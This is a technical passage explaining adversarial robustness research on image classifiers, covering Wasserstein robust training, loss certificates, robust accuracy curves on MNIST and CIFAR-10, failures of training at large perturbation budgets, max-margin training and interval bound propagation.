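A network of ReLU units can violate the condition however high the price, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Suppose the loss is ReLU(t), the price is 1 and the image is at t = −0.1. The slope there is 0, so an attacker who follows the gradient does not move, although moving to t = 0.4 would raise the loss by 0.4 for a penalty of 0.25. A higher price narrows the region just below zero where this happens but never eliminates it. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which computes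 t for positive inputs and eᵗ − 1 for negative ones. The slope of an ELU rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its curvature never exceeds 1. With an ELU in the same example, the slope at −0.1 is 0.90, and an attacker who follows the gradient reaches the single peak at 0.4.

When the penalised loss has a single peak, the worst change is unique, so Danskin's theorem applies and justifies updating the weights at the attacked image. In Cevher's counterexample, the loss is θδ. With a penalty of γδ², the attacker maximises θδ − γδ² and chooses δ = θ/(2γ). For small θ, the surrogate loss is then θ²/(4γ), which is smooth and has zero slope at θ = 0, so gradient descent stays at the optimum.

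Sinha and colleagues prove that WRM converges at the same rate as ordinary training of a non-convex model, apart from a fixed error if the attacker stops before reaching the maximum. Like ordinary training, it converges to weights where the slope of the objective is close to zero, which may not be the best weights.

They first compared ELUs and ReLUs on artificial points in a plane, where the correct boundary between the classes was a circle. The networks had two hidden layers, with four and two units. WRM pushed the boundary outwards, away from the larger inner class, with both kinds of unit, but the boundary was almost symmetrical with ELUs and lopsided with ReLUs.

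### A certificate for the average loss

The duality inequality also provides a certificate. For any ρ, the worst average loss on the test images is at most γρ plus their average surrogate loss, which anyone can compute if the search has a single peak. As ρ varies, the bound is a straight line that touches the true curve at one point, the distance the attacker actually moves at price γ. For a single image with gradient length 7, a linear loss and a price of 35, the figures are:

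| Distance √ρ | True worst rise in loss | Certified rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| 0.3 | 2.10 | 3.50 |

A lower price would tighten the bound at larger distances, but it might also break the concavity on which the calculation depends.

The bound applies to the average loss, so it doesn't show that any particular image is safe. An average worst-case loss of 0.1 could mean that every image has a loss of 0.1 under attack, in which case the network makes no errors. It could also mean that the attacker can push the true digit's probability down to 1% on about 2% of the images, with almost no loss on the rest. A low average still implies some robust accuracy. A misread image has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the average is at most 0.1, no more than 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of images can have an adversarial example within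 √ρ.

Sinha and colleagues also extend the guarantee from the training sample to the population it comes from, by adding an error term that depends on the size of the network. In one version the term grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of training images. For a network with 60,000 weights trained on MNIST's 60,000 training images, this factor is 1 before it is multiplied by other constants. They concede that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the term out of their plots.

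On MNIST, the plotted certificate stayed above the worst-case test loss that the attacks found, and it was nearly tight at the distance the attacker had moved the images in training. Even ignoring the error term, it was not a complete proof, because the inner problem was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images. For the others, 15 gradient steps may have missed the maximum and underestimated the surrogate loss.

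The certificate has not scaled well beyond MNIST. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, explain that it is tractable only for small networks whose smoothness one can bound. For larger networks, the calculation is infeasible or the bound is too weak to be useful. Their certificate treats the network as a black box and uses only the mean and variance of a bounded loss, so it works for large networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. It replaces the Wasserstein distance with the Hellinger distance, which compares how likely each image is under two distributions. Two collections with no images in common are at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1, however small the pixel changes between them. Their certificate therefore suits changes in the mix of images better than deliberate changes to each image.

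Working directly with the growth of the loss also avoids the smoothness condition. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) defines Δ(t) as the largest rise in loss that any change of size t or less can produce on any image in the dataset. For a limit on average squared distance, it plots Δ against t² and draws the lowest concave curve on or above the plot. The height of this curve at the limit bounds the rise in average loss.

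A classifier can be vulnerable even when its loss surface is flat around every image. If the loss on every image is flat up to a distance of 1 and then jumps by 2, an estimate based on gradients gives no rise at ρ = 0.25. Chu's curve gives 0.5, which is correct because the attacker can move a quarter of the images by 1 and leave the rest alone. Δ is hard to compute for a deep network, so Chu also derives a looser version that one can calculate layer by layer.

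### Five training methods on MNIST

Sinha and colleagues used WRM to train a network with three convolutional layers of ELUs, followed by a fully connected layer and a softmax. They set the price on perturbation to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average l2 length of an MNIST image (9.21). They also trained the same architecture on clean images and on attacks made with single gradient steps, repeated gradient steps and PGD. All the adversarial methods used l2 attacks. To match the budgets, they set ε for the other adversarial methods to √ρ̂, the root-mean-square distance that WRM's attack moved the images.

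All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly, so robustness at this level had little effect on ordinary accuracy. Under PGD attacks, the network trained on clean images made the most errors and the WRM network made the fewest. This was true for both l2 and l∞ attacks, although none of the networks had been trained with l∞ perturbations. Single-step and iterated attacks produced the same pattern.

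Surprisingly, WRM did better against l2 PGD than a network trained on l2 PGD at a matched budget. This may be because WRM concentrates on images with steep gradients, which are likely to fail first. Sinha and colleagues did not test this explanation, and differences between training runs could also account for part of the result.

The attacks were also weaker than those that became standard later, because they took only 15 steps and always followed the network's gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at the same ICLR conference relied on gradients that misled attackers. It did not examine WRM, because it covered only defences without certificates. The smooth ELU network has none of the sharp thresholds that hid adversarial examples in Mądry's network, and concavity makes misleading gradients less likely, but only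 at small distances.

### Measuring the stability of the loss surface

The distance the attacker moves an image can also measure how flat the loss surface is. Sinha and colleagues fixed the penalty on perturbation, attacked the test images and recorded the average squared distance they moved. A small average means that the loss around the images rises too slowly to outweigh the penalty for moving further.

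If the attacker stops at a peak of the penalized loss and no pixel limit interferes, the gradient of the loss at that point has length exactly 2γ times the distance moved, where γ is the penalty weight. With γ = 0.37, an attacker who stops after moving 0.1 has reached a point where the gradient length is 0.074. The distance also depends on curvature. With the same γ and an initial slope of 0.5, the attacker moves 0.68 if the surface has no curvature and 2.1 if the curvature is 0.5, so the squared distance is about ten times as large. The mean squared distance therefore reflects both the slope and the curvature of the loss. Because the distances are squared, a few unstable images can dominate the mean.

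The five networks' scores differed by orders of magnitude. WRM had the lowest score, and the ranking was nearly the same at every perturbation penalty. Because the scores are mean squared distances, a hundredfold difference in score corresponds to a tenfold difference in root-mean-square distance. Sinha and colleagues concluded that WRM defends against gradient-based attacks by reducing the gradients near the images.

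The network with the most stable loss surface was also the most robust. But this comparison covers only five networks of one architecture and cannot show that stability caused the robustness. WRM trains against nearly the same attack that defines the stability score, which partly explains its success on that score. The training methods also differ in how they distribute the attack over the images, which could affect robustness separately from stability. A clearer test would vary the size of the gradients while keeping the rest of training the same, or compare many networks trained by the same method.

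A low score can also come from a failed search. In an earlier example, a background pixel had no effect on the loss until its brightness passed 0.3, but turning it fully white raised the loss from 0.13 to 1.70. At a price of 0.37, that change would give the attacker a net gain of 1.2. An attacker who follows the gradient from a black pixel finds no slope and leaves it unchanged, so the pixel gets a perfect stability score. The score is reliable only where the attacker's objective has a single peak.

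Sinha and colleagues also gradually lowered the penalty on perturbing individual test images until each network made an error. When the original image was an 8, the network trained on iterated steps classified the altered image as a 2, the PGD-trained network classified it as a 0, and the other three, including the WRM-trained network, classified it as a 3. With WRM, the altered images looked like plausible examples of the wrong digit, both for the 8 and for the other digits they tried. The other networks' errors were less consistently understandable.

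Sinha and colleagues explain this by the direction of the gradients, which in the WRM network point towards images of other digits. A flatter loss surface offers one reason, since if meaningless speckles hardly raise the loss, the attacker has to change the strokes that distinguish one digit from another. The attacker may also simply need a larger change to fool a more robust network, which makes a visible change of shape more likely. They judged a small set of pictures by eye, so the result is suggestive but not a measurement.

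### Lower prices and larger budgets

The guarantees depend on a high price, meaning a small budget. To see what happens outside this range, Sinha and colleagues trained several WRM networks at different prices and attacked them all at one fixed price. Lowering the training price made the networks more robust, but each reduction helped less than the last. Performance declined gradually when the attacker's price was below the training price.

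Sinha and colleagues then repeated the comparison of the five methods with the price on perturbation halved, to about 0.18. At this price, the loss could curve upwards by only 0.37 before concavity failed, and it failed for over 10% of the training images, compared with 2% before. The differences between the methods became harder to see, and Sinha and colleagues describe WRM at this price as a heuristic, like the other methods.

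Sinha and colleagues also compared WRM, still trained with its squared l2 cost, with other methods trained against l∞ attacks. They set the other methods' budget to the average l∞ size of the changes made by WRM's attack. These budgets were fairly large because an l2 attack concentrates its changes on a few pixels. WRM performed about as well as the other methods when the training budget was small. With a large budget, it made fewer errors on clean images and against small attacks in both norms, but more errors against large attacks, especially in l∞.

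WRM can also penalize perturbations by their squared l∞ norm, but the proof of convergence no longer applies. The l∞ norm depends only on the largest pixel change, so the penalty adds no downward curvature along the other pixels. An ordinary gradient step would also apply the penalty to only one or a few pixels at a time.

Sinha and colleagues worked around this by taking a gradient step on the loss alone and then capping the size of each change at β. They set β so that the total amount cut off equals β times a constant that depends on the price and the step size. For a change of (0.12, −0.08, 0.04) and a constant of 1, β is 0.067 and the result is (0.067, −0.067, 0.04). PGD in l∞ also caps the changes, but always at ε, whereas β varies with the gradient. When the competing methods were also trained in l∞, WRM was again competitive at small budgets and worse at large ones.

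### Average loss and the number of errors

By 2022, the best defences still came from methods that attack each image separately, and Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) knew of no practical distributional method that matched them. Their paper, *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, extended the distributional approach to other training objectives, such as TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. They also let training adjust the weight of the penalty on perturbation instead of fixing it. Ordinary adversarial training is a special case of this framework, in which the penalty is zero up to a distance of ε and infinite beyond it, so the surrogate loss is the worst loss within the budget. On standard benchmarks, Bui and colleagues found that the distributional versions were more robust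 than the originals.

A distributional attacker is stronger than one with a separate budget for each image, but Bai and colleagues observed that earlier papers had tested distributional defences only with per-image attacks. This is true of the comparison of the five MNIST networks, though Sinha and colleagues compared WRM networks with each other using an attacker with a fixed penalty on perturbation. Bai and colleagues built an attack that limits the root-mean-square change over the whole test set and changes images with steeper gradients more. They tested it on published robust networks for CIFAR-10 and compared it with AutoAttack, a standard set of per-image attacks. The table shows average percentage accuracy.

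| Budget | AutoAttack | Distributional attack, cross-entropy | Distributional attack, adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ 8/255 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 45.46 |
| l2 0.5 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 61.69 |

With cross-entropy, the distributional attack was hardly better than AutoAttack in l2 and worse in l∞. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image has been misclassified, so the attacker uses some of its budget on images that are already wrong. The adjusted loss is negative while the network classifies an image correctly and stays at zero once it is misclassified, so the attacker gains nothing by moving that image further and can use the rest of the budget on others. WRM's attacker also maximises cross-entropy and has the same weakness.

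The mismatch between loss and errors also affects the training objective. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that minimising the worst average cross-entropy can select a network with almost no robust accuracy over one with perfect robust accuracy. Suppose one ten-digit classifier always gives the true digit a probability of 0.11 and each of the others 0.099, so it is never wrong but has a loss of 2.2. Another always gives the true digit 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, so it is always wrong but has a loss of only 0.71. If neither network's output changes under attack, WRM's objective is lower for the second.

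Le and colleagues prove that a loss ranks all classifiers by robust accuracy only if it equals a positive multiple of the error count, plus a constant for each label. Such a loss has no useful gradient, so it is unsuitable for training. The example above is extreme, and a network with a worst-case loss close to zero must make few errors under attack. But Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that were ranked in opposite orders by their estimates of worst-case cross-entropy and worst-case error.

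Certifying accuracy directly, rather than average loss, avoids the problem. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) does this by randomly transforming each input before classifying it. The guarantee covers Wasserstein shifts produced by the same kind of transformation.

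## How robust accuracy changes as the budget grows

Most of the accuracies so far are for a single budget, usually an l∞ limit of 0.3. A curve of robust accuracy against the budget ε gives more information. It starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. Its height at ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above ε, so the drop between two budgets is the share of images whose margins lie between them. The area under the whole curve is the average margin, counting misclassified images as having a margin of zero.

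In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) measured such curves for 18 networks. To test a network at each budget, they ran PGD 50 times on that network and 50 times on each of the other 17, and counted a test image as broken if any of these 900 attacks fooled the network being tested. The table gives percentage accuracies for seven of the networks.

| Training | Clean | l∞ 0.1 | l∞ 0.2 | l∞ 0.3 | l∞ 0.4 |
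|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 99.21 | 73.58 | 2.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD at 0.1 | 99.40 | 96.35 | 48.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PGD at 0.2 | 99.22 | 97.44 | 92.12 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| PGD at 0.3 | 98.96 | 97.90 | 96.00 | 91.76 | 0.22 |
| PGD at 0.4 | 96.64 | 94.69 | 91.57 | 86.49 | 77.47 |
| PGD at 0.45 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| PGD at 0.3, Mądry's network | 98.53 | 97.08 | 94.83 | 89.64 | 0.11 |

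For Mądry's network, accuracy falls by 1.5, 2.3, 5.2 and then 89.5 points as the budget grows, so nearly nine in ten test images seem to have margins between 0.3 and 0.4. The area under the curve, with the points joined by straight lines, is 0.33. Croce and Hein used a quite different method, searching for the smallest successful change, and got a similar average of 0.326 for an l∞-trained network from the same group.

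Attacks can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it, because they can miss adversarial examples. The measured curve can even rise with the budget if PGD searches a large region less well than a small one. The evaluator can correct this by counting a successful attack at one budget as a success at every larger budget, since an adversarial example found at 0.2 also lies within a budget of 0.3.

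### The limit at 0.5

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker with an l∞ budget of 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn any digit into the same grey image. A classifier gives that image a single label, which is correct for only one of the ten digits. The most common digit in the MNIST test set is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so the highest possible robust accuracy at this budget is 11.35%, which a classifier achieves by always predicting 1.

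The limit takes effect abruptly at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker controls every pixel. Below 0.5, rounding still restores every pixel that was originally black or white. These make up over 80% of an average image, so even at 0.49 the attacker can flip fewer than 157 of its 784 rounded pixels. The grey image possible at 0.5 therefore doesn't rule out high robust accuracy at 0.4 or 0.45.

A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so high reported accuracy at or above that budget is a sign of a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues use this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, with FGSM as the only attack. FGSM moves every pixel as far as it can, so at 0.7 a black pixel ends at 0 or 0.7 and a white one at 1 or 0.3. It never produces the uniform grey, and a network can learn to recognise digits from the patterns it does produce. Shaeiri,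 Nobahari and Rohban (2020) met the same problem with PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. Some of their networks appeared to train successfully at budgets of 0.5 and more, which they point out should be impossible. PGD can in principle stop a pixel halfway, but as long as the slope of the loss keeps its sign, each step pushes the pixel further towards the edge of its range.

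### Just past the training budget

In the table, the networks trained at 0.2 and 0.3 keep over 90% accuracy at their training budget, but almost none when the budget is 0.1 larger. A network trained with a different method, TRADES, shows a similar drop, from 94.11% at 0.3 to 0.05% at 0.4.

Mądry and colleagues suggest that the threshold filters in the first layer cause the drop, because training tunes them to the exact budget. With the filter ReLU(x − 0.3), a black pixel produces 0 up to a budget of 0.3, but at 0.35 it can produce 0.05. An image has roughly 600 black pixels, so the attacker can add up to 30 to the filter's total output. A pixel of full ink contributes 0.7, so this is as much as 43 such pixels would add. At a budget of 0.4, the attacker can add as much as 86 would. An average digit, with an l2 length of 9.21, is equivalent to about 85 pixels of full ink, so an attacker who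 could add nothing through the background at 0.3 can add about as much as a second digit would at 0.4. Filters that detect ink fail in the same way once the attacker can push white pixels below their threshold.

Another possible cause is that the training objective does not reward robustness beyond 0.3, but the decline is much more gradual for colour photographs, where the objective is the same. Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and measured robust accuracy of 46.47% at that budget, 26.63% at 12/255 and 12.33% at 16/255. Photographs have no clear gap between ink and background where a network could place a threshold. Mądry's group offered its explanation only tentatively, but the contrast between the two datasets supports it.

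### Why training fails at large budgets

Training at a larger budget does not always make a network robust to larger perturbations. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained Mądry's architecture at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1. Accuracy under the attack used in training was 95.53% at 0.1, 92.65% at 0.2 and 91.14% at 0.3. At 0.4, accuracy was 11.35% on both attacked and clean images. Both accuracies were the same at every larger budget except 0.7, where they were 10.28%. These two figures are exactly the shares of 1s and 7s, respectively, in the test set, so each network trained at 0.4 or above had learned to give one answer to every image.

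Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 was the largest budget at which this training could succeed, which they found understandable because larger changes are clearly visible. At budgets of 0.5 and above, no better result was possible, but the failure at 0.4 came from the training. Ding's group trained a network of the same design at 0.4, and it kept 77.47% accuracy, although at 0.45 the same method produced a network that gave the same answer for every image. Small differences in procedure seem to determine whether training succeeds near the largest workable budget.

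Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain the difficulty using a model with one weight θ and one input x = 1. The loss is ln(1 + exp(θx)), so training should make θ negative. An attacker who can move x by ε raises the loss to ln(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)).

| | No attack | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at θ = −2 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Loss at θ = 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
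| Loss at θ = 2 | 2.13 | 3.24 | 4.41 |
| Slope just left of θ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Slope just right of θ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

At a budget of 0.6, the loss still falls as θ becomes more negative, but the slope has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2. At 1.2, the attacker can turn the input of 1 into −0.2. Any nonzero weight then increases the worst-case loss, so the model does best by ignoring its input. Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to every linear classifier, with any number of classes, once the budget is large enough.

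Cross-entropy loss can be lowest for a classifier that gives every image the same answer, even when a more robust classifier exists. Suppose a linear classifier separates three images correctly with l∞ margins of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and training can only scale its weights up or down. Increasing the weights from zero lowers the average worst-case loss only if the budget is below the average margin, 0.33. At a budget of 0.35, the loss is therefore lowest when all the weights are zero and every image gets the same answer, even though the original classifier would withstand every attack on two of the three images.

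The theorem does not cover deep networks, but their initial weights are usually close to zero, and Liu's group observed a similar effect in experiments. During the first 500 updates on MNIST, larger budgets produced smaller gradients and slower progress. A network of ReLU units can also get stuck permanently. A unit that outputs zero for every image is immune to attack, so adversarial training tends to produce such dead units. If all the units in one layer die, later layers receive no information about the image and earlier layers receive no gradient. This happens mostly in narrow networks at large budgets.

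The kink at θ = 0 matters more near the end of training. As θ passes through zero, the worst input jumps from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the slope jumps by an amount equal to the budget. In a deep network, the worst change to an image can switch just as abruptly when the weights move slightly. The gradient can then stay large as training approaches a minimum, so the updates keep bouncing around. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gradients in the last updates were larger for larger budgets. To check that these abrupt switches were responsible, Liu's group moved the trained weights a little in two opposite directions and compared the adversarial changes on either side. The changes were nearly the same along a random direction, but much less alike along the direction in which the loss curved most.

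Ding and colleagues add an explanation based on margins. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.2 and the training budget is 0.4. The attack finds an image at distance 0.4 where a wrong digit's logit is 2 higher than the true digit's, and the training update reduces that gap.

| Distance from the image | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's lead before the update | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
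| Rival's lead after the update | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Training has lowered the lead at 0.4 from 2 to 1.5, as intended, but it has also moved the boundary from 0.2 to 0.1. Ding et al. prove that when the training budget is smaller than the margin, an update that lowers the worst lead at that budget raises a lower bound on the margin. When the budget is larger than the margin, the update raises an upper bound instead, which need not increase the margin itself. At the start of training, margins are close to zero, so a large fixed budget exceeds almost all of them.

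The supporting experiment used l2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2.5. At the end of training, 37.8% of the sampled training images had margins below 0.05, while some others had margins well above 2.5. Training had increased the margins of the easy images without doing the same for the hard ones.

### Gradual budgets and better starting weights

Both explanations suggest starting with a small budget. Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 0 to 0.4 during training, following either a straight line or a cosine curve, and compared the results with training at 0.4 throughout. All attacks in the table have a budget of 0.4, and the figures are percentage accuracies averaged over several runs.

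| Attack | Constant budget | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.44 | 98.92 | 98.94 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 91.42 | 93.36 | 93.31 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 89.14 | 91.54 | 91.21 |
| PGD with adaptive steps, cross-entropy | 84.82 | 85.64 | 86.09 |
| PGD with adaptive steps, logit differences | 85.30 | 86.54 | 86.83 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 iterations | 80.42 | 83.22 | 82.95 |

Raising the budget gradually during training helped under every attack. It also made training work over a wider range of learning rates, and let networks with a quarter or an eighth as many filters learn at a budget of 0.4, where a constant budget failed. Raising the learning rate gradually instead did not have the same benefit.

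At a budget of 0.4, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy the most on all three kinds of network, by about 10 points more than the 50-step PGD used in training. On Mądry's network at 0.3, it was no better than the best gradient-based attacks. The gradients at 0.4 therefore seem to be partly masked, and accuracies measured with PGD alone are probably several points too high.

Shaeiri and colleagues found that adversarial training from random weights stopped working at a budget of about 0.35, and changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made no real difference. When they started from a network already adversarially trained at 0.3, however, five more passes through the training images at 0.4 produced a network with 94% accuracy at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4, both under PGD with 200 steps. Raising the budget gradually from 0 during training gave 95% and 91%. Starting from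 weights trained only on clean images did not help.

Shaeiri's group measured the robust loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones to see why the starting point matters. When training started from random weights, the loss along this line was convex at small budgets but not at large ones, where gradient steps could stall. When it started from the weights of the 0.3 network, the loss was close to convex even at the larger budget. A straight line is only one path through a space with many thousands of dimensions, so this result illustrates the difficulty more than it explains it.

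Shaeiri's group also reports about 60% accuracy for the 0.4 network at an l2 budget of 5, twice the accuracy from ordinary l∞ training. The group used PGD attacks, which badly overestimate l2 robustness in networks with thresholds, so this gain may not be real.

### A separate budget for each image

A gradual schedule gives all images the same budget at any moment, though some digits lie much closer to a boundary than others. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, sets the budget separately for each image and tries to keep it equal to the image's current margin. For each batch, the procedure is:

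1. Separate the images that the network misreads and train on them without an attack.
2. Attack each of the others with PGD, using the margin estimated for that image on the previous pass as the budget.
3. Search along the direction of the resulting change, by repeated halving, for the point where the label changes. Its distance from the original is the new estimate of the margin.
4. If the distance is below a chosen limit, train on the boundary image. Otherwise, leave it out, since the image is already robust enough.

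Training at the boundary avoids the problem in the earlier example. The true digit and its closest competing digit have equal logits there, so any update that lowers the competing logit relative to the true digit's makes the model classify the point correctly and moves the boundary outwards. If the loss is smooth and the nearest boundary point is unique, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is a multiple of the gradient of the loss at that point, so ordinary gradient descent increases the margin directly.

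The method still depends on an attack finding the nearest boundary point. In early CIFAR-10 experiments, training on boundary images made the loss so flat around each image that PGD became less effective. Ding's group added the loss on clean images to the objective, with a weight of one third, to make the surface slope again. Surprisingly, this lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, presumably because the training attacks became stronger.

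The next table compares MMA training with a limit of 0.45 to PGD training with a gradually rising budget, under the same 900 attacks per image.

| Training | Clean | l∞ 0.3 | l∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, constant 0.4 | 96.64 | 86.49 | 77.47 |
| PGD, rising to 0.4 | 98.98 | 93.01 | 78.96 |
| PGD, rising to 0.45 | 98.89 | 93.29 | 87.28 |
| MMA, limit 0.45 | 98.95 | 92.59 | 85.24 |

MMA training works well but has no advantage over the simpler gradual schedule. Ding's group suspects that l∞ robustness on MNIST is too easy a task for giving each example its own budget to matter. The best robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 comes from a network trained up to 0.45, which scores 8 points higher there than one trained up to 0.4, as expected if accuracy collapses just past the training budget.

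These figures are also upper bounds. Ding's group ran a gradient-free attack on the MMA networks and found no weakness that PGD had missed, but it tested only 100 images, at a budget of 0.3. Given the Square Attack results, 87.28% at 0.4 is probably somewhat too high.

### The curve in l2

Accuracy on MNIST declines more gradually in l2, and greater robustness at large budgets noticeably lowers accuracy at small ones. The accuracies below come from 1,200 PGD attacks per image. The last column gives the l2 size of the smallest successful change that Carlini and Wagner's attack found for each image, averaged over 1,000 images.

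| Training | Clean | l2 1 | l2 2 | l2 3 | l2 4 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 99.21 | 86.61 | 22.78 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 1.57 |
| PGD at 1 | 99.30 | 95.06 | 46.84 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 1.95 |
| PGD at 2 | 98.76 | 94.82 | 72.70 | 14.20 | 0.21 | 2.32 |
| PGD at 3 | 97.14 | 90.01 | 71.03 | 38.93 | 4.71 | 2.54 |
| PGD at 4 | 93.41 | 82.34 | 66.25 | 43.44 | 12.18 | 2.53 |
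| MMA, limit 4 | 98.71 | 93.93 | 74.01 | 39.34 | 5.24 | 2.67 |
| MMA, limit 6 | 98.32 | 93.16 | 72.63 | 38.78 | 8.69 | 2.76 |

The network trained at 4 is the most accurate at budgets of 3 and 4 but less accurate than the network trained at 2 at every smaller budget, so the ranking of training methods depends on the test budget. WRM's standing against its competitors also changed with the budget. Raising the training budget from 3 to 4 spread the distances out without increasing their average. The lower and upper quartiles of the distances were 1.85 and 2.82 for the network trained at 2, and 1.38 and 3.75 for the network trained at 4. The margin argument predicts this pattern, in which easy images gain distance and hard ones lose it.

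Individual budgets do help in l2. MMA training with a limit of 6 comes within two points of the best network in the table at budgets of 1 and 2. It loses less than one point of clean accuracy, while PGD training at 4 loses almost six. At a budget of 3, however, PGD training at 4 is almost five points ahead of MMA. Raising the training budget gradually to 4 made little difference, since clean accuracy was only 93.68%. Part of the decline at the largest budgets may occur because changes of that size can alter the digit itself.

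### Lower bounds from intervals

Better attacks could lower all these curves further. Interval bound propagation, on which CURE builds, instead gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by carrying a range for each pixel through the layers. If c lists the centres of the ranges and r their half-widths, a layer that computes Wx + b produces ranges with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

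Suppose an image has a white pixel x₁ = 1 and a black pixel x₂ = 0. Two hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the true digit's score exceeds its rival's by 2h₁ − h₂.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x₁ | 0.9 to 1 | 0.78 to 1 |
| Range of x₂ | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.22 |
| Range of h₁ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 |
| Range of h₂ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| Guaranteed lead | 0.5 | −0.10 |
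| Smallest lead any attack can cause | 0.6 | 0.12 |

At a budget of 0.1, the guaranteed lead is positive, which proves that no attack can change the answer. At 0.22 the image is still safe, but the proof fails because the calculation combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.78, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1. No image can have both values of x₁. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the ranges for an ordinary deep network are usually too wide to prove anything.

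Certified training uses the calculation as its objective, computing the cross-entropy loss from the lowest possible logit for the true digit and the highest possible logit for every other digit. This loss is never lower than the loss under the strongest permitted attack, so reducing it improves a guarantee, whereas PGD training reduces only an estimate of the loss under that attack. Certified training also pushes the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow. Liu and colleagues cite this strong restriction as a reason to prefer PGD training, because provable methods had tended to reduce clean accuracy considerably.

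This method suits nearly black-and-white images. If a network first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, the few pixels an attacker can flip range from 0 to 1, and the rest are fixed. This probably helps explain why the provable training described earlier, which used a different kind of proof, certified far more digits after rounding than before.

Tracking ranges works much less well for an l2 budget. The smallest box that contains all changes of l2 length 1 lets every pixel take any value between 0 and 1, so the result would be useless. The first layer's ranges can be calculated exactly, since a change of length ε can move a weighted sum by at most ε times the l2 length of its weights, but later ranges again ignore that the attacker must share one budget across all pixels. The l2 guarantees described earlier therefore limit distances instead of ranges. They were 1.4 for an average lead in Qian and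 Wegman's network and 0.69 on average for analysis by synthesis, whereas the smallest changes found by attacks on the best MMA network average 2.76. These figures come from different networks, so they don't bracket any one network's robustness, but they indicate how far proofs lag behind attacks in l2.

### What the best possible classifier could do

A certificate or an attack applies to only one network. To find out whether another network could do better, we need to know the best robust accuracy any classifier could reach. Shaeiri's group proves that finding the best robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even when the distribution of images is fully known. For a finite collection of images, the problem becomes more manageable with optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently.

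The attacker tries to move images of different digits onto the same picture, because a classifier can give that picture only one answer. Two images can meet if their distance is at most 2ε, since each can then move halfway. The classifier may instead answer at random, with a certain probability for each digit. Let g(x) be the lowest probability of a correct answer for image x under any allowed attack. If several images of different digits can all meet in one picture, their values of g must add up to at most 1. The best possible robust accuracy is the highest average of g that satisfies these constraints.

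Suppose there are three images, a 3, a 5 and an 8. If the attack budget allows any two of them to be changed into the same picture, but not all three, the best choice is g = 1/2 for each, which gives a robust accuracy of 50%. If all three can be changed into the same picture, their values of g can add up to at most 1, which limits robust accuracy to 33%. A calculation that considers only pairs would still give 50% in the second case, which is a valid upper limit but not the lowest one. At an l∞ budget of 0.5, all ten digits can be changed into the same grey image, and the method reproduces the limit of 11.35% for the MNIST test set.

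The number of constraints grows very quickly with the size of the group. With 100 images of each digit, there are 450,000 pairs of images with different labels, but 10²⁰ ways to choose one image of each digit. Researchers therefore often consider only small groups of digits and accept a looser limit.

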